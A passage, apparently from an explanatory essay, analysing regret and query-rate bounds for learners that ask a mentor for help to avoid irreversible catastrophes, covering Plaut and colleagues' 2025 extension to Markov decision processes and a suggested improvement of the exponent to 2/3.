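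If n measurements describe each input, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with one measurement and a million rounds, the regret is 0.01 and the learner asks in 10% of the rounds. With ten measurements, the regret is about 0.52 and the learner asks in 72% of the rounds.

### Earning rewards as well

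The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this approach to Markov decision processes with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. The learner has to earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. Regret is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, minus the learner's total reward. If the mentor would have reached heaven and the learner is in hell, the difference in reward adds to the regret in every later round.

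The proof treats any step that takes the learner somewhere the mentor wouldn't have gone as a catastrophe. The total probability of such a step is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), and the step can cost at most T in reward. The regret is therefore at most of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

again up to logarithmic factors. The number of questions has the same order, so the average regret and the proportion of rounds with questions both vanish.

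They vanish slowly when the inputs are complicated. With ten measurements per input, both are of order T^(−1/22), which falls to 10% only after 10^22 rounds. The learner must also measure the distance between situations perfectly. Unlike Kosoy's result, this one guarantees only that the learner does nearly as well as the mentor, who may be far from optimal.

These rates are upper bounds too, and the paper's own general theorem leads to better ones. The algorithm has two settings: the expected number k of random questions, and the distance r at which an input counts as unfamiliar. With one measurement, and without constants and logarithms, the theorem allows

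k + T/k + 1/r questions and a regret of T/k + rT²/k.

Plaut and colleagues choose k = T^(3/4) and r = T^(−1/2), which makes both of order T^(3/4). If we choose k = T^(2/3) and r = T^(−2/3) instead, both are of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while T^(3/4) is about 32,000.

This calculation doesn't show that 2/3 is the best exponent either. Proving that would require a lower bound for classes of policies that are simple enough to learn. The impossibility theorem doesn't provide one, because the VC dimension in its construction grows without limit as the number of rounds increases.
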